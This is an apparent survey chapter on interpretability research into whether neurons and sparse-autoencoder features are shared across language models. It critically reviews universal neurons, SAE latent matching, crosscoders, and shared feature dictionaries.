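### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the method to single neurons. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile through five GPT-2 Medium models and five GPT-2 Small models. The models of each size were trained with different random seeds. They chose this as the most favourable case for finding matches, assuming that neurons that do not match across seeds are unlikely to match across models with larger differences.

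For the baseline, they multiplied the activations in each layer by a random matrix. This turns the layer's neurons into an equal number of random mixtures of neurons. The mixtures contain essentially the same information, but no single mixture has a special role in the network. If a neuron resembles some random mixture in another model as closely as it resembles any real neuron there, the match says nothing about neurons in particular. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted the baseline and averaged over the set $M$ of four other models:

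$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right).$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. They called a neuron universal if this *excess correlation* was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models. But Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 Small and has about the same share as GPT-2 Medium, so size can't be the whole explanation.

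A neuron with a good match in one replicate usually had one in the others too. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found the best correlation in each of the four other models, and the highest of the four exceeded the lowest by an average of only 0.049.

Most of the universal neurons have clear meanings. Many respond to a single word or part of a word, and neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet passed the threshold. Others respond to the previous token, position in the text, grammatical properties such as negation, or topics such as medicine.

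Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons by their effect on the output, which they could calculate from the weights without matching individual neurons across models. In all five replicates of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens became more common after about the middle of the network. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a group largely replaced them. Five models from a second family, Pythia, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Yet few individual neurons had a counterpart even in models that differed only in random seed.

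A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), examined when universal neurons form by comparing five replicates of GPT-2 Small at three checkpoints, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. Most of these neurons had therefore formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, but the study does not show how much earlier they formed.

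The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% passed 0.6. Nandan and colleagues counted universal neurons separately for each pair of models, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four models before counting, so the former's figure of 5.71% for GPT-2 Small isn't directly comparable to the latter's 4.16%.

Nandan and colleagues then set the output of all universal neurons to zero, which substantially changed the model's predictions. They report that zeroing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed little. This second result is hard to believe because the model does much of its computation in these layers, and it needs replication before anyone builds on it.

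### Pythia and Mamba

Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons, so Wang and colleagues compared the two architectures by matching the latents of sparse autoencoders instead. They chose Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which are similar in size, use the same tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of each model (12 in Pythia, 24 in Mamba). They then ran one million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia latent, found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent.

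The average was 0.74. Interpreting this average requires knowing what two very similar models would score, so Wang and colleagues made two more comparisons.

| Pythia-160M latents compared with | What differs | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same model | Autoencoder seed | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia-160M | Autoencoder and model seeds | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | Seeds and architecture | 0.74 |

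The Mamba score is 0.26 below a perfect 1, but 0.19 of that gap is present even when the model is unchanged. Changing the model's seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only another 0.02. When Wang and colleagues matched neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

The figure of 0.02 is probably a little too low. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia latent had 589,824 possible partners in Mamba but 294,912 in the other Pythia, and having more candidates can only raise the maximum score. The difference also varied between latents. More than 60% scored about the same in both comparisons, but for the middle 90% the Mamba score ranged from 0.22 below the Pythia score to 0.14 above it.

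Matched latents tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent from layer 5 of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 10 of Mamba. Repeating the comparison with RWKV-169M, another recurrent architecture, gave slightly lower scores but similar results overall.

The RWKV model was also trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of architecture, so they kept the data and tokenizer constant. They can therefore attribute the remaining difference largely to architecture, but the experiment does not test the effect of training data. A Mamba trained on Chinese text or computer code might share far fewer latents with Pythia. The result supports a claim about small models of three architectures trained on one English-language corpus, with only one model each for two of the architectures.

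#### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the complexity of latents from the texts on which they were most active. Simpler latents matched better. Those with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a suffix. More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two matched latents responded to the same theme but with different strengths on different examples. Below about 0.2, most latents had no discernible meaning.

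A high score can therefore reflect a feature's simplicity as much as agreement between two models. Complexity lowers a latent's scores in both Mamba and the other Pythia, so Wang and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the Pythia score from the Mamba score. The correction helps isolate the effect of architecture, but it doesn't show how much the models have learned in common. Two models with the same tokenizer receive the same tokens as input, and a latent for the word "the" could recur for that reason alone. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the 0.74 comes from the shared input, but Wang and colleagues do not include one.

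#### An induction circuit without attention heads

Mamba can continue repeated patterns although it has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues used *path patching* to find out how. They gave the model random sequences of the form A, B, ..., A, after which it should predict B, and altered versions in which a different token replaced B. They then replaced one internal activation with its value from a run on the altered sequence, let the change affect the output only along selected routes, and measured the result.

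When they replaced Mamba's recurrent state at layer 17 just before the second A, the model's raw score for B fell by 8 to 10 points. No replacement at any other layer lowered it by more than 2.2. Tracing the information backwards from layer 17 gave the following circuit:

1. At the token after B, a short convolution, which mixes each position with the three before it, writes information about both A and B into the recurrent state.
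2. At the second A, the model retrieves B from that state.

In a transformer, the earlier attention head stores information about A at B's position, where the induction head reads it. Mamba stores the combined information about A and B one token later, which Wang and colleagues call the "off-by-one" motif. They found the same delay when Mamba processed the sentences about Mary and John. They do not know why it occurs, but the architecture does not require it.

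The two circuits correspond in function and in how their steps relate, but not in their components. This is good evidence that the induction algorithm does not depend on attention. However, it comes from one Mamba model, and Wang and colleagues compared the circuits only qualitatively.

### Pairs from one family

Lan and colleagues concede that two models may learn different latents, but they hypothesize that the latents which do match are arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, the matching latents should be close together in the other.

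The four main pairs are Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models in each pair come from the same developer and model family, so the results cover differences in size and generation within a family. They do not show that models from different developers share an arrangement of features, even though the paper describes its models as diverse.

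Lan and colleagues first matched latents by correlation and then removed many of the matches:

- They dropped latents with a space, a line break, common punctuation or padding among their five highest-activating tokens.
- They required the two latents in a pair to share at least one of those five tokens.
- They removed cases in which several latents had the same partner.

The filters typically left about 20% of the pairs, with a range of roughly 10 to 30%, and only 7% for the Llama pair. They are defensible, since a latent that is active on an exclamation mark may represent almost anything about the preceding sentence, but they raise the scores. In a test with two autoencoders on one small model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised the similarity from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The scores therefore describe the best-matching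 fraction of each dictionary.

For these pairs, Lan and colleagues compared the latents' directions with two measures. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) discards directions with little variation, then finds the weighted combinations of the rest that correlate most strongly between the models. RSA (representational similarity analysis) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then correlates the two models' lists of distances.

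SVCCA and RSA can give very different scores for the same pair of layers. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA but only 0.195 on RSA. With randomly paired latents, the scores were 0.009 and 0.0004. Both results are well above this baseline, but they support claims of different strength. SVCCA can give a high score when one space is a stretched and rotated version of the other, but stretching changes the distances that RSA compares. The matched latents in these layers therefore have a similar arrangement up to a linear transformation, but the distances between them are much less similar.

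Gemma 1 2B and its own fine-tuned version scored 0.84 on SVCCA but only 0.25 on RSA, so the RSA score of 0.195 is less poor than it looks. The clearer difference is in the share of feature pairs that passed the filters, which was about half with the fine-tuned model.

#### A shared teacher

The two Gemma 2 models are also more closely related than their sizes suggest. According to their technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained smaller models by distillation from a larger model's next-token probabilities. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) identifies the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the teacher of both the 2B and 9B models.

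If so, the pair shares a developer, a tokenizer and a teacher, and the two models may have similar features because they learned to imitate the same outputs. The score of 0.70 is therefore good evidence that the arrangement persists across model sizes within this lineage, but weak evidence that two models would arrive at it independently. The Pythia pair is more informative about independence because each model learned directly from text, although both learned from the same text in the same order.

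#### The control with random weights

An autoencoder can find interpretable latents, especially ones for single tokens, even in a transformer with random weights, because some of the structure comes from the text. Lan and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights everywhere except the token embeddings. If similarity came only from the text, the latents from the two models should still match. Scores were very low on both measures, and only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters.

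The 1% of pairs that survived in the control should be compared with 2 to 4%, not the usual 20%, because the control used weaker autoencoders. Lan and colleagues trained these on 100 million tokens, while the Pythia autoencoders in the main comparison were trained on about 8 billion. With the weaker autoencoders, only 2 to 4% of pairs survived even between trained models. The control still supports the conclusion that training creates some of the similarity, but by a much smaller margin than 1% against 20% suggests.

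### How much depends on the autoencoder

Wang and colleagues' score of 0.81 showed that two autoencoders can learn different features from the same model. To study this directly, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on one model with the same data in the same order, varying only the seed that sets each autoencoder's initial weights.

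Because both dictionaries described the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions and had no need for correlations. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

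Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, including one that responded to definite articles and similar words in formal legal language, which a single training run could easily have missed.

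These percentages depend on how the autoencoders are set up and trained. Larger dictionaries agreed less, longer training raised agreement, and the type of autoencoder also mattered. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect of autoencoder type in a much larger experiment. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also repeated the measurement with other types of autoencoder.

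| Autoencoder type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK, which keeps the largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Basic ReLU autoencoders were the most reproducible, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Wang and colleagues used this type, while Paulo and Belrose obtained their 30% and 42% with TopK autoencoders. The measured agreement between models can therefore depend on which autoencoder a universality study uses.

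Autoencoders can also share a seed without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues used this collection to compare the 2B and 9B models. The two models have residual streams of different widths, so their autoencoders can't have started from identical directions, but nobody has measured whether the shared seed affects the comparison.

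#### Different latents in the same subspace

Training for longer does not remove the instability entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the TopK autoencoders fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions.

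Yet the unstable latents had structure as a group. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and nearly the same dimensions in every run. A subspace calculated from one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as it described the ones it was calculated from.

Suppose, for example, that one dictionary has three latents along the perpendicular axes $x$, $y$ and $z$, and another has a latent along the diagonal between them. The cosine similarity of the diagonal with each axis is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.7, the diagonal has no match, although the three axes together can reproduce it exactly.

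Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly in every run, but the twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, though some unstable latents in real models may have another cause.

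As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of latents was stable across seeds, even though automatically generated explanations of the latents could still score highly. Reproducibility across seeds is therefore a useful check on whether an interpretable-looking latent reflects anything the model has learned.

#### One latent against several

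Dictionaries can also differ in how finely they divide a feature. One may have a single latent for the days of the week where another has seven, one for each day. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, worked out the effect on the match. If $a$ is the activation of one latent and $b$ that of the other, they measure the overlap by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}},$$

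which is nearly the same as the correlation when both are rarely active. Let $a$ belong to the general latent and $b$ to one of the narrow ones, and let $s$ be the fraction of the general latent's squared activation that falls on the texts where the narrow latent is active. If the two have equal activations on those texts, the numerator is $s\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{s}\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, so the overlap is $\sqrt{s}$. With seven equal parts, each weekday latent scores only $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.38, although the two dictionaries together cover exactly the same days.

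Comparing decoder directions could give the opposite result, because in this idealised case all eight latents have the same direction, so every pair would match perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree completely. Two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

They therefore allow a latent to have several partial counterparts. Their method distributes each latent's share of the total squared activation over the other dictionary's latents while keeping the overall mismatch low. Two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's share to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's share. A list of matched pairs would not show that the first latent covers roughly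 half of what the second does.

These results also depend on the text. With the same trained dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues found about 2.6% more mismatch on stories about families than on stories about animals. They could not establish a difference between the two topics in three larger models.

### What a failed match can mean

If a researcher finds a latent in one model but no good match for it in another, the second model may lack the feature. There are other possible reasons, and the researcher can test most of them.

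| Possible reason | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The second model does not represent the feature | Train a classifier to detect it from the model's activations |
| This run of the autoencoder missed it | Train more autoencoders with other seeds |
| Several narrower latents cover it | Combine their activations before matching |
| The dictionaries divide a shared subspace differently | Compare the subspaces |
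| Two latents respond to one theme with different strengths | Compare the texts on which each is most active |
| The sample contains too few relevant tokens | Use more text, or text about the topic |

Only the first reason counts against universality. The classifier check is also limited, because a model's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its output. But if a classifier also fails to find the feature, the evidence that the feature is missing is much stronger.

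Match rates between models need a similar comparison, with the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model as the ceiling. Two TopK dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, so if 25% of the latents in one of them had a partner in another model's dictionary, that would not be strong evidence that the models differ. Researchers can measure the ceiling by training a second autoencoder on each model, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia. They can also avoid matching by training one dictionary on several models at once, as *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does with Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3.

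## Training one feature dictionary on several models

A shared dictionary removes the need to match features from separate dictionaries, but the training procedure then influences which latents the models share. A procedure that favors latents that serve every model will produce many of them, so a high count of shared latents partly reflects the procedure as well as the models.

### How a crosscoder works

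A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare models. With two models, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Both models process the same text, which gives activations $h^A$ and $h^B$ at a chosen layer of each.
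2. Each model has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds the two encoders' outputs to get a single list of latent activations, $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^A h^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B h^B + b)$.
3. Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the common list $z$.

If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions that latent $i$ adds to the two reconstructions, training minimises

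$$\|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right).$$

Because the decoders are separate, the two models can represent a feature in different directions, and even in spaces of different width. To find out whether a latent belongs to both models, researchers usually compare the lengths of its two directions. The *relative decoder norm* is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

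A value near 0.5 marks a latent as shared. Near 1 it is exclusive to A, and near 0 it is exclusive to B.

### Why the loss favours shared latents

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why this loss favors shared latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder, but it also reduces the reconstruction error of both models. If representing a concept lowers one model's error by $g$ and adds $c$ in penalty, an exclusive latent lowers the total loss by $g-c$ and a shared latent lowers it by $2(g-c)$. When the dictionary is too small to represent every concept, its latents go to the shared ones.

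Suppose two models each have 200 equally useful concepts, 100 of which they share. Together they have 300 distinct concepts, and a third of these are shared. A crosscoder with 100 latents would use them all for shared concepts, so the models would appear to have everything in common. With 200 latents, half the dictionary would be shared. The crosscoder would need 300 latents to show the correct proportion. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that real dictionaries are far too small for the models they are trained on, which would make this bias likely in practice.

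A concept exclusive to one model can still be included in the dictionary if it is useful often enough, or if one latent combines several such concepts. This is roughly what happened in a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, where the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones and many responded to unrelated things.

The opposite error, where a shared feature looks exclusive, is also possible. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, notes that the sparsity penalty can cause this by shrinking a latent's directions unevenly. Minder et al. (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, recommend a variant called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text. *ChronoLens* also trains a "null" crosscoder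 with the same data and dictionary size, and accepts the real one only if it has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the null. A natural equivalent for comparing models would be a crosscoder trained on two models that differ only in random seed, which would show how many exclusive latents appear when the training recipe is the same.

### Reserving latents for each model

Most early crosscoder comparisons paired a base model with its own fine-tuned version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. All four models are transformers, so although the paper calls these comparisons cross-architecture, the results concern differences between model families rather than between basic kinds of computation.

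The models in each pair have different tokenizers. When one has the token "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", the alignment procedure adds tokens to the shorter piece until both cover the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token. This worked for more than 99% of sampled texts.

In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance, reserving 5% of the 131,072 latents for each model and leaving 90% shared. A latent reserved for Qwen has no connection to Llama, so training doesn't favour making it useful to both models. In artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

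Several of the reserved latents had political content. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested them by *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

| Model | Exclusive latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Adding it produces propaganda; subtracting it reduces censorship |
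| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Adding it produces assertions of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Adding it makes the model refuse even a sandwich recipe |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As in Qwen3-8B |

They also checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then judged how similar the texts were. All the latents in the table received the highest exclusivity score, meaning that the translated direction did not reproduce the effect. However, a poor map could produce the same score. Fitting minimises average error, so the map may translate rarely active features badly.

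The Party-alignment latent appeared in all three runs of the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with different seeds, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in two. The Party-alignment latent also appeared in the DeepSeek model, but that model, as its name indicates, derives from Qwen3-8B, so this is weaker evidence of replication than finding the latent in an unrelated model would be.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for finding candidates to investigate, because most of the latents labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They also apply exclusivity to representations rather than concepts, so Llama may have learned the Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's. The design also can't estimate how much two models share, since the researchers chose the 5% themselves.

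### Shared latents that point in opposite directions

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many MLP blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, whereas a *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, 2026) trained a small model of each kind from scratch. Both had five layers and the same number of active parameters. They learned from the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, so the training data can't explain differences between them.

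An ordinary crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their decoder directions for the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the standard objective overestimates shared structure when models differ substantially. They switched to a method that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, in which some latents must use the same direction in both models and are penalised less. These latents capture much of the common structure, so the others can specialise.

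The resulting dictionary had 18,940 latents shared by both models, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, so 82% were counted as shared. Except in the group forced to have common directions, however, the shared latents' directions did not closely match between the two models, and some were exactly opposite. The relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of vectors, so two opposite vectors of equal length still give 0.5.

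Low cosine similarity is weaker evidence against sharing than Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, because separately trained models have no common coordinate system. But unrelated coordinates would almost never produce exactly opposite vectors by chance. The remedy itself may be one cause. If some latents must add the same vector to both models, others may have to correct the result by adding a vector to one model and subtracting it from the other. Such a latent would describe a difference between the models, but it would count as shared under the norm criterion.

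The number of latents counted as shared also depends on the cut-off. Chaudhari and colleagues count a latent as shared if its shorter direction is at least 60% as long as its longer one, while the initial rule in *ChronoLens* only requires the ratio to be above 25%. A latent with directions of length 1 and 0.4 would be exclusive under the first rule and shared under the second.

### One dictionary for four families

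The crosscoders described so far can calculate latents only when every model is running. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) wanted a common dictionary that works with one model at a time. They trained it on base models from four developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

Each of the four models has its own tokenizer, so the researchers extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment procedure to more than two models. On English web text, all four tokenizers produced the same single token in 93% of cases, and only 9 of about 11,500 passages could not be aligned to the end. Most of the failures involved scripts such as Khmer, which some of the tokenizers split into fragments of characters.

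Each model has its own encoder and decoder for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. At each position, training proceeds in three steps:

1. Every encoder gives each latent a score. The method scales the four lists of scores to equal length, adds them, and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals for all four models.
2. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from that model's scores for the selected latents.
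3. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activations from every other model's scores, which pushes a latent to represent the same thing everywhere.

In half the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone. The activations need scaling because their typical size differs between the models by a factor of about a thousand. In an earlier version without scaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

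Dedicated autoencoders, one for each model, explained 83.1% of the variance in activations on average, and SharedSAE explained 80.3%. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the real activations with SharedSAE's reconstructions, the models predicted text almost as well as they did with reconstructions from the dedicated autoencoders. One dictionary can therefore describe these four models with little loss, but reconstruction alone doesn't show that a given latent means the same thing in each model.

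#### Letting each model choose alone

Ognev and colleagues tested for agreement by correlating each latent's activations between models. They also tested Universal SAE and SPARC, two earlier methods from work on image and multimodal models. For each batch, Universal SAE encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model, and every model's decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from those latents. SPARC selects latents jointly, like SharedSAE, but doesn't balance how much each model contributes to the selection.

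Joint selection guarantees part of the agreement. Suppose that it makes a latent active on the same small share of tokens in two models, but that the latent's strengths on those tokens are unrelated, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Over all tokens, including the many zeros, the correlation is still about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, this is 0.8, even though the models share only the tokens that the method imposed on them. Ognev and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement, selecting latents separately for each model.

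| Method | Variance explained, one model at a time | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, separate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated autoencoders, matched afterwards | 83.1% | – | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | – | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |

SPARC leads under joint choice and falls to zero when the models choose separately, so a study that reported only the joint figure would have ranked the methods the wrong way round. (The correlations for SPARC and Universal SAE come from shorter training runs than their reconstruction scores.)

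The zero exaggerates SPARC's failure, however. When each model selected latents on its own, Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's latents, while OLMo used 31,097. Pairs that include Gemma therefore cover only heavily used latents, and their median correlation was 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs include thousands of rarely active latents on which the models disagree, and these pull down the overall median. SharedSAE still came first, but by less, when Ognev and colleagues took an equal number of each method's most-used latents and compared the 50 positions at which each latent was most active. Two models typically shared 33 of these positions under SharedSAE, 28 under Universal SAE, 19 under SPARC and 13 with matched dedicated autoencoders.

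Separate choice doesn't remove the influence of training either. SharedSAE's score of 0.79 is slightly above the 0.77 obtained by matching two dedicated autoencoders trained on the *same* model with different seeds. Four different models can't be more alike than one model is to itself, so the score is this high because training rewards agreement, while separately trained autoencoders vary with their seeds. In an earlier configuration, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 and left reconstruction of each model's own activations almost unchanged.

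The reward also makes the dictionary poorly suited to finding differences between models. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents, 0.07% of the total, that responded in just one model. A feature that only Gemma has would not help reconstruct the other three models, so training may leave it out, and it would then be part of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain.

#### Same meaning, partly different effects

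Agreement in meaning is a more independent test, because training never directly rewarded it. Ognev and colleagues selected 90 latents and had each one labelled four times, once for each model, using the texts on which it was most active in that model. For 88 of them, all four labels described the same concept. The rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower, because these latents were chosen partly because their activations already correlated.

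The latents' effects on the output agreed less across models. The researchers added a latent's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This underestimates the agreement because translations don't count as overlap. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Steering with latents for broad topics often worked in several models, but latents for months, large quantities or citation years never steered any of them. The researchers therefore describe the functional agreement as partial.

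Ognev and colleagues say their experiments establish only that "a shared dictionary can be learned for the evaluated model roster". The roster is four base models with between one and two billion parameters, and they trained and tested the dictionary mostly on English educational web pages. The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train the dictionary, and they infer that the agreement comes from the models rather than from shared training text. However, this test changed only the text used to evaluate the dictionary. The four models' own training data may overlap a great deal, and that overlap could still explain the agreement.

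### Attaching a model afterwards

A stronger test might be to add a new model to a dictionary that has already been trained. Ognev and colleagues trained dictionaries on three of their four models at a time, then attached the fourth. When the added model alone selected the latents, it reached on average 97.9% of the explained variance of its dedicated autoencoder. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three-quarters of its blocks, reached 97.2%. Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer made none of the models used to train the dictionary, slightly exceeded its dedicated autoencoder.

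In this test, only the pattern of when each latent should be active carries over to a new model. Each model has its own directions for the latents, so adding a model requires training an entire encoder and decoder, about 134 million parameters for a model as wide as Llama-3.2-1B. Success means that a linear encoder can largely recover the pattern from the new model's activations, and that the latents are enough to rebuild those activations.

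*One Adapter Pair per Model* gets a similar result with a different method. It first maps four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has a pair of linear adapters, one into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small networks. The paper then trains a sparse autoencoder on the common space, with 32 latents active at a time. It later adds OLMo-2-7B, changing only that model's adapters.

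On held-out text, the overlap between two original models' sets of active latents was 0.59 to 0.61, where 1 would mean identical sets. At that level, two models share about 24 of their 32 active latents. Pairs that included the added model, OLMo, overlapped just as much, at 0.60 to 0.61. Random sets would have an overlap of about 0.001.

This agreement arose partly because the researchers trained OLMo's adapters to place each text at the average position of the four original models. The high overlap on new text shows that OLMo's activations contain the information needed to do this, and that the dictionary is expressive enough to describe them. It does not show whether OLMo's later layers use that information in the form of these latents. Attaching a network with random weights would be a useful control, since its activations also carry information about the input.

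Replacing OLMo's activations with reconstructions from the shared dictionary raised its average prediction loss by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.13 for a dedicated autoencoder and 4.5 for setting the activations to zero. The shared latents and OLMo's adapters together therefore preserve most of the information that the later layers use. However, this result covers all the latents at once and doesn't establish the role of any one of them.

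The conclusion is limited further because the researchers selected models that were already compatible with Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, they tested whether a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B could pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. The maps for Qwen, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. Those for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, and the researchers excluded these models. OLMo was new to the dictionary but had already passed this test. The researchers successfully attached ten more models, but these all came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, so they added little independent evidence.

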